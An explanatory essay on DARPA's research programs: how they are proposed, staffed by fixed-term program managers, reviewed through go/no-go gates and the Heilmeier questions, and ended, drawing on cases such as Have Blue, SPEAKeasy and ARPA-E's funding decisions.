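# How DARPA starts, tests and ends research programs, and whether alignment research could be held to similar terms

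## DARPA and the life of one of its programs

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is a funding agency inside the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. It pays companies, universities and other laboratories to develop technologies that could change what the American military can do. It distributes most of this money through programs, each of which has a technical goal, a manager and an end date. Such programs produced stealth aircraft and the ARPANET, the computer network from which the internet grew.

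DARPA was created in response to Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. Four months later, on 7 February 1958, Secretary of Defense Neil McElroy issued a departmental directive setting up the agency, then called the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). President Eisenhower gave it three assignments, which *Introduction* (Windham and Van Atta, 2019), the opening chapter of a collection on the agency, lists as space, missile defense and the detection of nuclear tests. ARPA was also a response to the complaint that rivalry among the armed services had let the Soviets get to space first. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) notes that, after early criticism, ARPA avoided hiring program managers from the services.

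NASA, founded later in 1958, absorbed much of ARPA's space work, and about half of ARPA's people either followed that work or went back to the services. In 1961 Jack Ruina became the first scientist to direct the agency, and under him it began smaller technical programs in computing, materials and behavioral science, with the general aim of preventing technological surprise. DARPA still has that mission, but now also aims to create surprises of its own. The word "Defense" was added to the agency's name in 1972, removed in 1993 and restored in 1996.

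For fiscal year 2026 Congress gave DARPA $4.322 billion, and the President has requested $5.039 billion for 2027. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the official table of the department's research spending, lists another $467 million for 2026 from a separate law, which brings the year's total to $4.789 billion. A further $697.7 million for DARPA's share of the Golden Dome missile defense project is in a different account. DARPA's regular 2026 budget is only about 3% of what the department spends on research, development and testing. Roughly 8% of the regular budget goes to basic research, 40% to applied research and 49% to advanced technology development. DARPA funds fundamental science, in physics and mathematics for instance, as a means to some new capability, whereas the National Science Foundation funds university research that often has no particular technical goal.

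DARPA has a small staff for its budget. In 2019 Windham and Van Atta counted about one hundred program managers and about one hundred other government employees, who handle contracts, legal work, personnel and security. Outside contractors support the staff. The 2019 budget was $3.427 billion, or about $34 million for each program manager.

None of these people do the research. DARPA has no laboratories of its own, so it can stop paying for an idea without having to find other work for a permanent research staff. An agency with its own laboratories has scientists to pay next year whether or not this year's idea worked.

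### From the director to the performers

Stephen Winchell, who earlier ran an AI and autonomy portfolio elsewhere in the Pentagon, has been DARPA's director since May 2025. He oversees six technical offices, each with its own director: Biological Technologies, Defense Sciences, Information Processing Techniques, Multi X, Strategic Technology and Tactical Technology. In May 2026, the agency gave the Information Innovation Office back its ARPANET-era name, the Information Processing Techniques Office, and renamed the Microsystems Technology Office the Multi X Office (DARPA, 2026). Officials quoted in DefenseScoop's *DARPA renamed and reshaped 2 key technology offices* (2026) said the change widened the agency's research scope. Most writing on DARPA uses the older names.

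DARPA's Defense Sciences office works closely with academic researchers. The Strategic Technology and Tactical Technology offices work with the military services and often pay engineering teams at defense companies to build a demonstration system, such as a new kind of unmanned aircraft.

Each office has program managers, who DARPA says typically serve less than five years. A program manager proposes a program, gets it approved and funded, writes the public call for proposals, picks the teams and supervises them. Program managers have only two layers of management above them, the office director and the agency director, with their deputies. Richard Van Atta, a defense analyst who has studied the agency for decades, told Congress in 2007 that nobody tells program managers what to do, though they need approval from both directors before starting.

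The teams that do the work are called performers, and they are companies, universities or laboratories under contract. Each performer's work is a project, and a program usually contains several projects. A typical program has a budget of tens of millions of dollars and runs for three to five years. Azoulay and colleagues give an example from ARPA-E, the Department of Energy's agency modeled on DARPA, where a $30 million program might fund ten teams at $3 million each.

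Managers spread the money like this on purpose. If nobody knows which of four technical approaches will reach the goal, the manager can fund all four. Three can then fail while the program succeeds, so the number of failed projects is a poor guide to the number of failed programs. Projects and programs can also be hard to separate. Cheney and Van Atta (2019), in *DARPA’s Process for Creating New Programs*, found that some programs grew out of small projects that DARPA had been funding for years, so it was hard to say when those programs began.

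### From an idea to a signed contract

Real DARPA programs start less neatly than the textbook case, in which a program manager talks to both the military and researchers, and matches a capability the military knows it lacks with something researchers know has recently become possible. Have Blue, which produced the first prototype stealth aircraft, is a good example because Cheney and Van Atta reconstructed its history from the first conversation onward.

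In 1974 Chuck Myers, a Pentagon official responsible for air warfare programs, mentioned an idea for a combat aircraft to Robert Moore, the deputy director of DARPA's Tactical Technology Office. Soviet air defenses had made flying into Soviet airspace very dangerous. Myers wanted an aircraft whose shape and coatings alone would make it hard to detect by radar, infrared, sight or sound, without escort planes to jam the enemy's radar. He called it Harvey, after the invisible rabbit in the play. Moore gave the job to Ken Perko, a program manager just recruited from the Air Force who knew something of earlier work on hard-to-detect drones. The idea came before the manager in this case, the reverse of the usual account.

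A manager then checks whether an idea is any good by talking with military liaisons, convening scientists for a workshop, or flying a few of them in for a day of argument. DARPA also makes small early awards, called seedlings, to move a concept from "disbelief" to "mere doubt". At ARPA-E, this stage takes up to 18 months of a manager's three-year term. Perko went directly to the aircraft companies and asked how they would achieve an extremely small radar signature. Most proposed slight improvements, but DARPA wanted a reduction by an order of magnitude. The agency paid for small preliminary studies at Grumman, McDonnell-Douglas and Northrop, and then for formal studies at McDonnell-Douglas, Northrop and Hughes. Lockheed was not invited because it was not considered a maker of tactical aircraft. It heard about the project and asked to take part without pay, and the director, George Heilmeier,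 agreed.

The manager next pitches a plan to the office director and then to the agency director. The plan sets out a technical goal, a budget, a schedule and measures of progress. The manager also has to answer the Heilmeier questions, a short list that George Heilmeier drew up for judging proposed programs. The directors may approve the plan, refuse it or send it back for more work.

By the summer of 1975, only Lockheed and Northrop had credible designs. Perko, Moore and Heilmeier concluded that only a full-scale aircraft in flight would convince anyone, but Heilmeier refused to go ahead unless the Air Force backed the program. The Air Force was reluctant because it expected a stealthy aircraft to perform badly in other respects and wanted to protect its own new fighter, the future F-16. Malcolm Currie, the Pentagon's head of research, agreed with the Air Force chief of staff, General David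 Jones, that the Air Force would support the program as long as no money for it came out of existing Air Force programs. Heilmeier therefore had the backing of the likely customer before the second phase began in 1976.

Companies joined Have Blue through private approaches. Today, a manager with an approved program normally publishes a solicitation on the federal government's contracting website, often as a Broad Agency Announcement. DARPA's offices also issue general calls for ideas that fit no existing program. One of these, the *MXO Office-wide Innovative Solutions Opening*, promises a scientific review by government staff against published criteria. The Multi X Office has also invited potential proposers to a three-day DARPA event in Chicago in November 2026.

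Other science funders commonly choose proposals by peer review, in which outside experts score each proposal and those with the best average scores get the money. Averaging tends to favor proposals that nobody objects to, and some research on peer review finds a bias against novelty. A DARPA program manager, by contrast, can select teams without asking outside reviewers, and often picks teams whose approaches compete with or complement one another. Under a legal power called other transaction authority, the agency can also sign agreements outside most federal procurement rules, and a manager can get millions of dollars to a research team very quickly.

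### Phases and transition

The work then proceeds in phases. Performers report their progress every quarter, and in many programs they also present their results to each other, even to rivals. The manager reads the reports, visits the performers, argues with them, and can change the plan. According to Windham and Van Atta, DARPA does not hold anyone to a milestone that proves unrealistic, and its contracts allow for adjustment. A phase may end with a go/no-go review, in which DARPA decides whether a performer or the whole program continues.

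DARPA hopes that each program will end in a "transition", in which a military service, a company or another agency takes up the result. It needs such a partner because it normally stops at proof of concept and does not build equipment for use in the field. It made an exception for a network of seismic sensors to detect Soviet nuclear tests, and then had to run the network for about twenty years before the Air Force took it over. The transition of Have Blue went about as well as one can. DARPA developed the prototype between 1976 and 1978 and supported the Air Force's follow-on work until 1981, and a new generation of aircraft followed, beginning with the F-117A. Many transitions are harder, because a technology that changes how a service fights will usually threaten something the service already does and likes.

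### Four ways to end

When people say that DARPA "kills" research, they may have any of four different events in mind.

The smallest kind of ending is the loss of a single performer. At a review, the manager drops a team that has missed its targets, and the program continues with the others. Tony Tether, the director from 2001 to 2008, relied heavily on such reviews. In a gentler version, Have Blue had narrowed its field of aircraft companies to two before the expensive phase began.

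A program can also run to its planned end and get no successor. The contracts expire, the manager's term is probably close to expiring as well, and a further program would need a new pitch and a new approval. DARPA does renew lines of work that it believes in. It has funded computing, stealth and unmanned aircraft through successive programs, usually with a new manager and a harder goal each time. But work ends unless DARPA decides to renew it, whereas at most institutions that fund research over long periods, work continues unless someone decides to stop it. The drawback is that outsiders have trouble telling why a line of work ended. The idea may have failed, the Air Force may have taken it over, or the one person at DARPA who cared about it may have gone back to a university.

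DARPA itself sometimes ends a program early and moves the money elsewhere because it concludes that the program won't work or isn't worth its cost. Windham and Van Atta treat this as normal, since they think an agency whose programs never failed would be taking too little risk. They give few examples, though, and the clearest one in their chapter reflects poorly on the system. Project AGILE, ARPA's research effort in support of the Vietnam War, ran for about a decade with little oversight before the director Steven Lukasik, who considered it an embarrassment, shut it down and moved parts of it into another office.

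Finally, someone outside DARPA can end the work. Congress can withhold the money, a military service can withdraw its support, or a contractor can quit. The most expensive case was the Future Combat System, a plan for robotic ground warfare that DARPA took on with the Army at the end of the 1990s. The Army rushed it into procurement, and the decision was no longer DARPA's when the Secretary of Defense eventually cancelled it after about $20 billion of spending.

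DARPA looks at results and decides to stop in only two of the four cases, the dropped performer and the early termination. Counting expired contracts and congressional votes as "ended programs" too would make the agency look far more willing to stop work over poor results than it may be.

### Which DARPA?

This describes a typical program, but DARPA's practices have changed over time. In the 1960s Ruina gave his office directors and managers great freedom, and they could carry unspent money into the next year and fund unsolicited proposals. Azoulay and colleagues describe both the 1960s and the 1990s as periods of broad calls and bets on the right people. Heilmeier, director from 1975 to 1977, and later Tether emphasized milestones and go/no-go reviews. Under Tether the share of DARPA's money going to academic researchers also fell by half, while the total stayed level. Van Atta thinks there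 "is not and should not be a singular answer" to the question of what DARPA is.

The evidence is also patchy. As of 2018, Azoulay and colleagues knew of only one pair of academic researchers, Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, whom DARPA had ever given access to its internal archives. Cheney and Van Atta studied nine programs, most of them through one interview and background documents, and several of the people they interviewed called their own program atypical. They also warn that DARPA, like most organizations, publicizes its successes more than its failures. This bias matters for a study of how programs end, because the public record is likely to be thinnest on programs that stopped early.

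## Program managers with fixed terms

A DARPA program manager needs permission to start a program but very little to run it. Jinendra Ranka, a program manager from 2008 to 2013, compares the manager to a chief executive and the office and agency directors to a board in *DARPA—Enabling Technical Innovation* (2019). In his account, the directors review progress against the goals and metrics the manager promised. They can give a successful program more money, order a change of course, or terminate the program. Most of them have been program managers, so they know what to ask.

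Program managers are mostly free to run their programs as they see fit. Larry Jackel, who ran robotics programs under Tony Tether, recalls in *Program Management at DARPA* (2019) that he reported to senior management about once a year on each program and had nearly full autonomy the rest of the time. Joshua Elliott, a manager from 2017 to 2023, describes a similar yearly schedule in the Statecraft interview *How to Run Good DARPA Programs*. Between reviews, a manager can visit performers, change the metrics as the technical problem becomes clearer, and even help with the research. Jackel, a physicist who knew machine learning, suggested ways for the robotics teams to use it and helped plan the field tests. Elliott's programs held working-group calls five times a week and brought everyone together every six months, sometimes as many as 200 people.

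Managers can largely decide which performers get money, but they share the choice with their superiors and don't control how much money there is. Jackel had perhaps a hundred proposals to read, and DARPA typically received five to ten times as many as it could fund. He appointed a few government employees to review them with him, and together they ranked the proposals. The director's office then decided how far down the list to fund, based on how much money it had. Elliott took his choices to a meeting with his office's leadership, who approved them.

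### Hired for a few years

DARPA can hire program managers outside the usual civil service rules, which Azoulay and colleagues say lets it recruit quickly and pay more competitively. Ranka started work three weeks after his interview with the director, although he had minimal management experience and knew little about DARPA beyond the ARPANET. Elliott was about to take a year's leave from the University of Chicago to run a startup when he got a call from a program manager he had met once. Most of his interview was a practice pitch for a program. He told Statecraft that DARPA wanted people with ambitious ideas, drive and the ability to communicate, and that it did not think much about management experience. He said that about nine times in ten, new managers end up running a modified version of the program they pitched, or a different program.

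A program manager's first contract lasts two years. DARPA can decline to renew it, and a manager who feels unsupported can leave at any time. Ranka says that managers usually stay three to five years and that DARPA has to replace about a fifth of them each year. Elliott stayed for six years.

Managers also have unusual freedom in the agreements they offer. Besides ordinary grants and contracts, DARPA can use its other transaction authority to set special terms for a prototype or negotiate who will own the intellectual property. This flexibility matters to a company that wants to sell the result commercially and would otherwise avoid government work.

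### What managers choose when nobody makes them follow the reviewers

Managers who are free to ignore outside experts might still follow them. This is hard to check at DARPA, where managers can choose projects without outside review. ARPA-E does collect scores from outside experts because, as Azoulay and colleagues explain, clean energy is more politically vulnerable than defense. Its program directors, who do the same job as DARPA's program managers, don't have to follow the scores. In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Goldstein and Kearney (2024) compared the projects ARPA-E chose with the ones it would have chosen by score alone.

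The data cover the scores of 1,216 full proposals that researchers submitted to ARPA-E between 2009 and 2015. On average, three outside reviewers graded each proposal from 1 to 5 on its likely impact, its technical merit, the team's qualifications and the management plan. The program director then considered the proposal, the reviews and the applicant's reply, and recommended which projects to fund. ARPA-E's director nearly always accepted the recommendation. ARPA-E selected about 31% of the proposals.

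High scores helped, but much less than they would under ordinary peer review. Each extra point in a proposal's average score was associated with a 19-percentage-point higher chance of selection, compared with 47 points if ARPA-E had ranked proposals by average score alone. A regression on average score that controlled for program differences explained only 13% of the variation in which proposals were selected.

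Goldstein and Kearney also worked out where each program's cut-off would have fallen if scores alone had decided funding. For a program that funded nine proposals, the cut-off was the ninth-highest average score. They called any funded proposal below the cut-off "promoted". Of 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55% were promoted. The share was 52% when they ranked proposals by their lowest score and 47% when they ranked them by their highest. Choosing without regard to scores would have produced a share closer to 69%, so by this measure the program directors were closer to ignoring the scores than to following them. The measure is crude because it treats a proposal that just missed the cut-off like one that every reviewer disliked, and because an average of three scores is noisy.

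The program directors seem to have favored proposals that at least one reviewer strongly supported. A high top score improved a proposal's chances, and a low bottom score did little harm once the top score was taken into account. Proposals that reviewers called "creative" also did better than others with the same average score, but this evidence is weaker because the word appeared in only 2% of reviews and was one of fifteen the study tested.

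Some of the gap between scores and choices may come from the wish to back several approaches at once. ARPA-E's program on batteries for electric vehicles selected nine of 74 proposals, and its projects included new anode materials, new manufacturing processes and designs without lithium. The median reviewer in the study wrote only six reviews, and someone who sees so few proposals cannot know that one of them is the only serious attempt at a battery without lithium.

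Goldstein and Kearney counted publications, patent applications and signs of commercial interest, such as private investment, and found no consistent difference between promoted projects and the rest. The two exceptions were both among projects promoted despite a low minimum score, which were 14 percentage points less likely to produce a patent application and, on weaker evidence, 11 points less likely to produce any of the three kinds of result. But 165 projects is a small sample. For projects with a low average score, the standard error on patent applications is large enough that the true gap could be about 20 points in either direction. Goldstein and Kearney also could not observe what the high-scoring proposals that ARPA-E rejected would have achieved. Their study shows that program directors use their discretion and that the projects they promoted did not look obviously worse after a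 few years, but not whether they chose better than the reviewers would have.

### Why a fixed term might make stopping easier

A manager who backs disputed ideas will need to drop some of them. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that giving managers discretion to choose projects may work badly without active management afterwards. At ARPA-E, that management includes cancelling some projects that miss their milestones. The question is whether a manager who will leave in four years finds dropping projects easier than someone with a permanent post.

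If the head of a permanent laboratory admits that the central idea of a two-year-old program isn't working, colleagues may lose their jobs, and the head may lose a position built over decades. A DARPA manager in the same situation was going to leave anyway, and Azoulay and colleagues note that a program's failure does not necessarily affect the manager's next career move. The manager also has little time left, and continuing with an approach that isn't working takes up months when the same people and money could go toward another one.

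DARPA's attitude to failure should help too. Ranka estimates that only five or ten programs in a hundred meet their goals and reach users, but he does not call the rest failures. In his view, a manager fails by misunderstanding the problem, choosing poor metrics, or missing risks that a diligent person would have found. A manager who did the work properly can report that the problem was too hard without much damage to their reputation. This makes bad news easier to deliver, but it also makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for failure, because the directors who approved the program also judge whether the manager was diligent.

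If the manager still can't bring themselves to end the program, a successor will take over who did not invent it and has not spent years defending it. The successor can change its direction or let it end. Jackel's handover was fairly easy because the two robotics programs he took over as his first assignment were already ending. He spent six months watching field tests and asking questions, worked out what was limiting the robots' performance, and then proposed three new programs to address it, largely with machine learning.

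Elliott changed course without waiting for a successor. Over about four years he had put $10 million to $12 million into software that extracted causal relationships from text, using older language-processing methods and large hand-designed databases of linked facts. When large language models arrived, he told Statecraft, he "ripped out" the complicated machinery and replaced it with a fine-tuned language model, which worked as well on the first attempt and in some cases much better. Elliott thinks a manager can fail by not fully understanding the problem, asking the wrong question, or getting the timing wrong. He classes his case as a technical failure, because the premise was reasonable when he pitched it but he had not foreseen how fast the field would move. He abandoned a method but kept the goal, which is easier than giving up both. Progress outside his program prompted the change, rather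 than a test that his own teams had failed.

The case for fixed terms has other gaps. An ARPA-E program director typically creates only one program in a three-year term, and canceling it could mean leaving with nothing to show for it. Managers with a good reputation can go on to senior research posts, so some do have a career stake in looking successful. Ranka says the real excitement of the job is seeing your own idea through from start to finish. A manager may also leave before the bad results come in. The fixed term therefore probably does more to help a manager drop one team out of four than to end the whole program.

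Managers may also be slow to hear that something is wrong. Jackel's predecessor warned him that people who depended on him for funding would treat him like a king, and Jackel found that people never contradict a program manager. Elliott's problem was that he took on too many programs. He told Statecraft that because managers have only four to six years, they start thinking about the next program as soon as they have sold the last one. At some point, he says, things begin to get overlooked.

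All of this rests on the recollections of former managers and on reasoning about incentives. None of these accounts compares managers on fixed terms with permanent ones doing the same job.

### What rotation costs

*Transitioning DARPA Technology* (Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, 2001), a study that DARPA paid for, traced 18 programs that the agency had started around 1991 and drew on interviews with past and current managers. Interviewees described the agency's "four year" policy on managers' terms as an obstacle, because many programs do not fit into four years. They suggested hiring a manager for as long as the program lasts, or paying someone at fairly low cost to keep championing it after the manager has gone.

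Many also said that it could take up to a year to solicit proposals, choose one and negotiate a contract, despite DARPA's special contracting powers. Ranka's more recent timetable makes this plausible. He allows about a month to write the public call and get approval to release it, 45 to 60 days for teams to respond and another two months to evaluate the proposals, so roughly five months pass before the manager has settled any contracts. Getting the program itself approved can take from a few weeks to years. A manager who spends one year on approval and another on contracting has two years left of a four-year term. The programs Ranka describes typically run for four to six years, so the manager who promised the results will often leave before they are due.

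The next manager inherits the program and may not want it. Ranka says that managers typically don't come to DARPA to run other people's programs. Companies in the Technology Reinvestment Project, a DARPA effort to develop technologies with both military and commercial uses, told the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies that new managers cared more about their own new programs than about helping the old ones reach customers. A 1999 study by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, had also found that a program's objectives shift when one manager hands it to the next. A fresh look is supposed to allow such changes, but a company halfway through building something to the old objectives may see only wasted work.

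A newcomer can also stop the wrong program. SPEAKeasy was a program to build a radio that could do the work of several military radios by changing its software. In April 1996 it performed better than expected in a military exercise. Six months later a new DARPA director decided that the agency should leave the field and took back the last thirty months of funding. The Army and the Air Force were reluctant to take over, although an Air Force laboratory eventually kept the work going at a low level. Then the program manager happened to mention SPEAKeasy to a Pentagon official at a retirement ceremony. The official was enthusiastic, and their conversation led to a joint radio program based largely on SPEAKeasy's technology. The new director had no attachment to the program, which is what the argument for rotation recommends, but nearly lost a technology that the services later used. Managers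 told the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies that endings like this make companies and the services wary of investing alongside DARPA.

DARPA also loses knowledge when its managers rotate out. According to the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, high turnover and poor record-keeping left the agency with a weak institutional memory of both its successes and its failures. The institute's researchers first used documents, interviews and agency records to list successful DARPA technologies from the 1990s. When they later traced the 1991 programs one by one, they found that the list had missed half of that group's successes. If successes are forgotten this easily, the reasons for failures are unlikely to be remembered much better. Those reasons matter because, as Ranka observes, most of the supposedly new ideas that people bring to DARPA have come up repeatedly, and an experienced manager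 knows what is wrong with them. Departing managers take some of that experience with them, though the contractors who support them often stay longer and preserve part of it.

The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies recommended matching each manager's tenure to the expected length of the program, along with better training and handovers, but DARPA has kept the short terms. Longer terms would leave fewer programs without anyone who cared about them. They would also remove much of the reason to expect managers to end programs early, because doing so would end their own jobs. The institute had been asked how DARPA could get more of its technology into military use, so it had more reason to worry about programs losing their main supporter than about programs going on too long.

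## The Heilmeier questions

George Heilmeier became director of DARPA around the end of 1974. He had spent the 1960s at RCA's laboratories in Princeton, where he invented the liquid crystal display, and left because the company was developing it too slowly for him. He then worked on electronics and computing research at the Pentagon until Malcolm Currie talked him into running DARPA. In an interview with DARPA (2007), Heilmeier recalled that within a couple of weeks he thought he had made a big mistake. The agency had good people working on weapons systems, but he thought it lacked depth in some areas of science. Some office directors told him to talk to them and not to their staff.

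Heilmeier responded by reading every DARPA order, the document a director had to sign before the agency could fund a project. Some of his predecessors had stopped reading the orders before signing them. He wrote comments on each one and sent it back. If the sender replied that Heilmeier had misunderstood, he walked to their office to talk about it. People began to think harder about what they sent him.

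In these discussions, Heilmeier and his staff criticized each other's projects and agreed to "institutionalize" one set of questions for everybody. He called it the Catechism, after the question-and-answer lessons that churches use to teach doctrine. Some researchers disliked being asked any questions. One visitor from a university told Heilmeier that his job was to get the money to researchers without asking them to account for results. The same attitude was behind Heilmeier's dispute with AI researchers.

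The questions stayed in use after Heilmeier's time as director. By 2007, some DARPA office directors had them printed on the back of their business cards. According to a colleague's tribute reprinted in Cheung and Howell's *George H. Heilmeier* (2017), he also took them to Bellcore, a telephone research company he ran in the 1990s, where every project needed answers to them.

### The wording

The current list of questions comes from DARPA's web page *Heilmeier Catechism*, where the agency says it uses them to assess every proposed program. Heilmeier's own wording comes from the 2007 interview.

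| Subject | DARPA's current wording | Heilmeier's wording in 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What are you trying to do? Articulate your objectives using absolutely no jargon. | What are you trying to do? |
| Current practice | How is it done today, and what are the limits of current practice? | How is it done today and what are the limitations of current practice? |
| New approach | What is new in your approach and why do you think it will be successful? | What's really new in your approach and why do you think it can succeed? |
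| Importance | Who cares? If you are successful, what difference will it make? | Assuming you're successful beyond your wildest dreams, what difference does it make to national security? |
| Risks | What are the risks? | What are the risks […] and do you have a risk reduction plan? |
| Cost | How much will it cost? | How much is it going to cost? |
| Time | How long will it take? | How long is this going to take? |
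| Exams | What are the mid-term and final "exams" to check for success? | What are the midterm and final exams? |

Heilmeier was speaking thirty years after the event, so his version may not be the original. It is more demanding about risks, though, because a manager can answer DARPA's current question by listing what might go wrong, while Heilmeier also wanted to know what the manager would do about it. Only his version mentions national security, and DARPA's more general wording is easier for other agencies to borrow.

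He called the questions on time, cost and exams "blocking-and-tackling" questions, a football term for the unglamorous basics. He seems to have thought of the exams as ordinary good management, like having a budget.

Other lists have a different number of questions but nearly the same content. Cheung and Howell give nine because they separate "Who cares?" from the question about what difference success would make. They also add "payoffs" to the question about risks. Combining the questions about cost and time gives seven.

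### What makes a good answer

*The Hidden Questions Behind The Heilmeier Questions* (2026) gives the most detailed advice on answering the questions. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which the US government set up in 2022 on DARPA's model, wrote it for people who want to become program managers there.

The question about the objective tests whether applicants know what they will deliver. ARPA-H wants one sentence on the health problem and another on the "thing" that will exist at the end, such as a device or a method. Weak answers describe the technique instead, or use words that only a specialist understands. A reviewer can later compare a clear objective with what the teams have built, but almost any work would satisfy an objective like "advance the science of sensing".

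ARPA-H's example of poor reasoning about current practice is that the problem persists because "Nobody is currently doing my cool technology". A good answer identifies the technical obstacle, explains why existing methods can't overcome it, and gives figures for how far short they fall. These figures can become the baseline for the program's tests, and they let a reviewer check whether others have caught up. If a company has since solved the problem, there may be no reason to continue the program even if every team is on schedule.

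When asked what is new in their approach, applicants have to explain why the idea was impossible five years ago and why nobody will have carried it out five years from now without ARPA-H. An applicant who proposes using AI to discover new therapies has to say which kind of AI, what data it needs, and how its output would lead to a treatment. These answers contain assumptions that a reviewer can revisit as technology changes. For example, Joshua Elliott's software for extracting causal relationships from text relied on older language-processing methods, which large language models overtook.

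An answer about importance is weak if it offers a 2% improvement when ARPA-H hopes for something like a tenfold one, or if it doesn't name anyone who would use the result. Heilmeier's phrase "beyond your wildest dreams" helps separate the value of success from its likelihood. If complete success would change very little, there is no need to argue about whether the idea will work. But the answer is less useful halfway through a program, since most of the benefits would come years later. At that point, a reviewer can do little more than ask the intended customer whether they still want the result.

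A good answer on risk names the step most likely to fail. "The technology might not work" is too general, because it is true of every program DARPA should be funding. ARPA-H suggests building milestones around these risks, so the answer on risk is one of the most useful for a later review. If the hardest step comes early, the agency can find out that it is impossible before paying for all the easier ones.

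ARPA-H programs usually last three to five years and cost between $50 million and $150 million. The agency wants applicants to break the cost down by phase and major task rather than give a single round number. Reviewers can easily spot overspending and delay, but these are weak evidence of whether the idea will work, since a program can be on time and on budget while pursuing something that will never succeed.

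Anyone should be able to judge whether a program has passed its exams. ARPA-H contrasts a target, such as reaching 70% of the population, with a promise to calculate how many people the program reaches and a claim that it reaches "a lot of people". Only the target gives a reviewer something to check. ARPA-H also wants an independent third party to validate the measurements.

Only this last question of the eight requires a test, and none requires the manager to state what result would end the program. If a program fails an exam, the director could end it, but could also allow another year, lower the target or replace a team.

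ARPA-H goes further than DARPA's wording. It asks which milestones a program must meet to enter each phase and expects go/no-go gates at which unsuccessful ideas and teams stop. However, it tells applicants to think about how the manager will use those decision points but to leave this out of the document.

The exams also come late in the application. ARPA-H tells candidates to spend 99% of their first one-page document on the objective, current practice, the new approach and importance, and to answer the question on risks very briefly. Candidates who advance then develop their answers on risks, time, cost and exams. This order makes some sense because it is hard to write a good exam for a program that nobody has designed yet, but it means ARPA-H has already decided that it likes the idea by the time it sees the exams.

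### Have Blue in eight answers

Have Blue, the stealth aircraft program that Heilmeier approved, shows what a full set of answers might look like. The answers below are a reconstruction from his interview and the case study by Cheney and Van Atta, not a document DARPA wrote at the time. Everyone who described the program in these sources already knew the aircraft had worked.

**Objective.** The program aimed to build a combat aircraft that would be extremely difficult for enemy radar to detect and track. Heilmeier described the goal in these terms to Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, during a three-hour meeting about six projects that he called "silver bullets".

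**Current practice.** The Air Force and Navy sent large groups of aircraft, some carrying equipment to jam enemy radar. Jamming was unreliable, and Israel had lost many aircraft to surface-to-air missiles in the 1973 war.

**New approach.** Aircraft designers normally aimed for high performance in flight. DARPA would instead minimize the radar cross-section, a measure of how large an object appears to radar, and accept whatever flight performance resulted. Secret reconnaissance aircraft already used a few of the techniques, which gave some reason to expect success, but nobody had seriously tried to apply them to an aircraft that carried weapons.

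**Importance.** The United States could attack heavily defended targets deep in Soviet-controlled territory. This would help NATO deter or fight the Soviet bloc without using nuclear weapons.

**Risks.** The aircraft would be unstable in flight, and the Air Force did not want DARPA to build it. DARPA dealt with the instability by using a flight control system from an F-16 instead of inventing one. Heilmeier says he went to see General David Jones, the Air Force chief of staff, and found in the office the general who had already refused to help. In his account, Jones listened to the briefing and ordered that general to cooperate. Cheney and Van Atta instead credit Currie's deal with Jones for the Air Force's cooperation.

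**Cost.** High by DARPA's standards. Cheney and Van Atta do not give a figure.

**Time.** Two years until the aircraft flew, which is another reason Heilmeier gives for borrowing parts.

**Exams.** The mid-term exam would be the comparison of designs in 1975, which left only Lockheed and Northrop. The final exam would be whether an aircraft could fly and still be hard to detect. Have Blue flew successfully in 1977, and the Pentagon immediately started an Air Force program to have operational aircraft within four years.

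The answer on exams depends most on hindsight, because it is easy to call the 1977 flights a final exam now that we know they went well. DARPA certainly wanted a large reduction in radar signature and a flight demonstration, but neither source gives a numerical pass mark that DARPA set in advance for the flying aircraft.

Heilmeier would not go ahead with the program without the Air Force, and he remembers thinking before he saw Jones that if the chief said no, "that's it". This was close to a kill criterion, although it had no stated date and concerned the customer's support rather than a technical result. Heilmeier based it on his own judgment about what the program needed, and he didn't have to state it to answer the eight questions.

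Other silver bullets show why a successful example can make the questions look more powerful than they are. One was a command system that would quickly answer a military commander's questions from several databases. Its objective was clear and its importance obvious, but Heilmeier told DARPA that at the time they hadn't "the foggiest idea" how to produce it, and they did not succeed while he was director. Another was a high-energy laser in space that could shoot down ballistic missiles. More than thirty years later, he said, the country still had not managed it.

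Of these three projects, stealth had the strongest approach. It had a definite design principle, some earlier work to build on, and an existing control system that DARPA could put into the aircraft. A director who looked only at the projects' objectives and importance might have approved all three with equal confidence.

### Counting changes instead of survivors

DARPA's interviewer asked Heilmeier how many projects survived the questions. He didn't remember, and said a better question was how many had changed because of the discussions. He apparently saw the questions as a way to improve proposals as much as to reject them.

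Former managers describe the questions similarly. In The Learning Agency's *Does The Heilmeier Catechism Need A 2.0?*, a collection of views from people who have worked at DARPA and similar agencies, Elliott calls them a "dynamic tool" meant to make people revise their ideas. Adam Russell, an anthropologist who managed programs at DARPA and led ARPA-H in its first months, reports in Issues in Science and Technology's *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure* that managers often need months to answer them credibly.

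The number of changed projects would be harder to interpret than the number of survivors, though. A manager might change a proposal because a question exposed a real flaw, or because they had learned what the director liked to hear. Heilmeier gave neither number. When the interviewer asked whether the questions had a major effect on quality, he said they had some influence, then talked about the better people DARPA had begun to attract. The effects of the questions and of the better people are hard to separate because they happened at the same time.

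His preferred measure also affects how programs end. If managers can keep revising a proposal until it passes, few ideas will be rejected at the approval stage. The agency then depends on later reviews to stop the ones that don't work, and reviewers need something in the original answers that they can hold the manager to.

### ARPA-H adds two questions and removes them

ARPA-H originally had ten questions. In ARPA-H's *The hidden questions behind the Heilmeier Questions* (2023), the ninth was about cost, accessibility and user experience, with the aim of "equitable access to all people". The tenth was about how people might misunderstand or misuse the program, and how to prevent that. Jason Matheny had introduced that question when he was director of IARPA, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA.

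Both additions cover ways a program could meet its technical goal and still turn out badly. A new treatment does little for public health if most patients can't afford it, and a method for engineering viruses could help someone make a weapon. The Institute for Progress' *Preventing the Misuse of Breakthrough Health Research* praised ARPA-H for including both questions, with particular attention to biosecurity.

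ARPA-H's August 2026 guide for program manager candidates has only eight Heilmeier questions. Its *Program Manager Application* web page had kept all ten but reworded the ninth to be about reaching "everyone". ARPA-H also removed two items from the guide's advice on risks: whether a program's results could have dangerous uses or worsen health inequities, and whether the public might think the government was intruding on civil rights. A candidate who relies on the new guide therefore gets no prompt to think about misuse.

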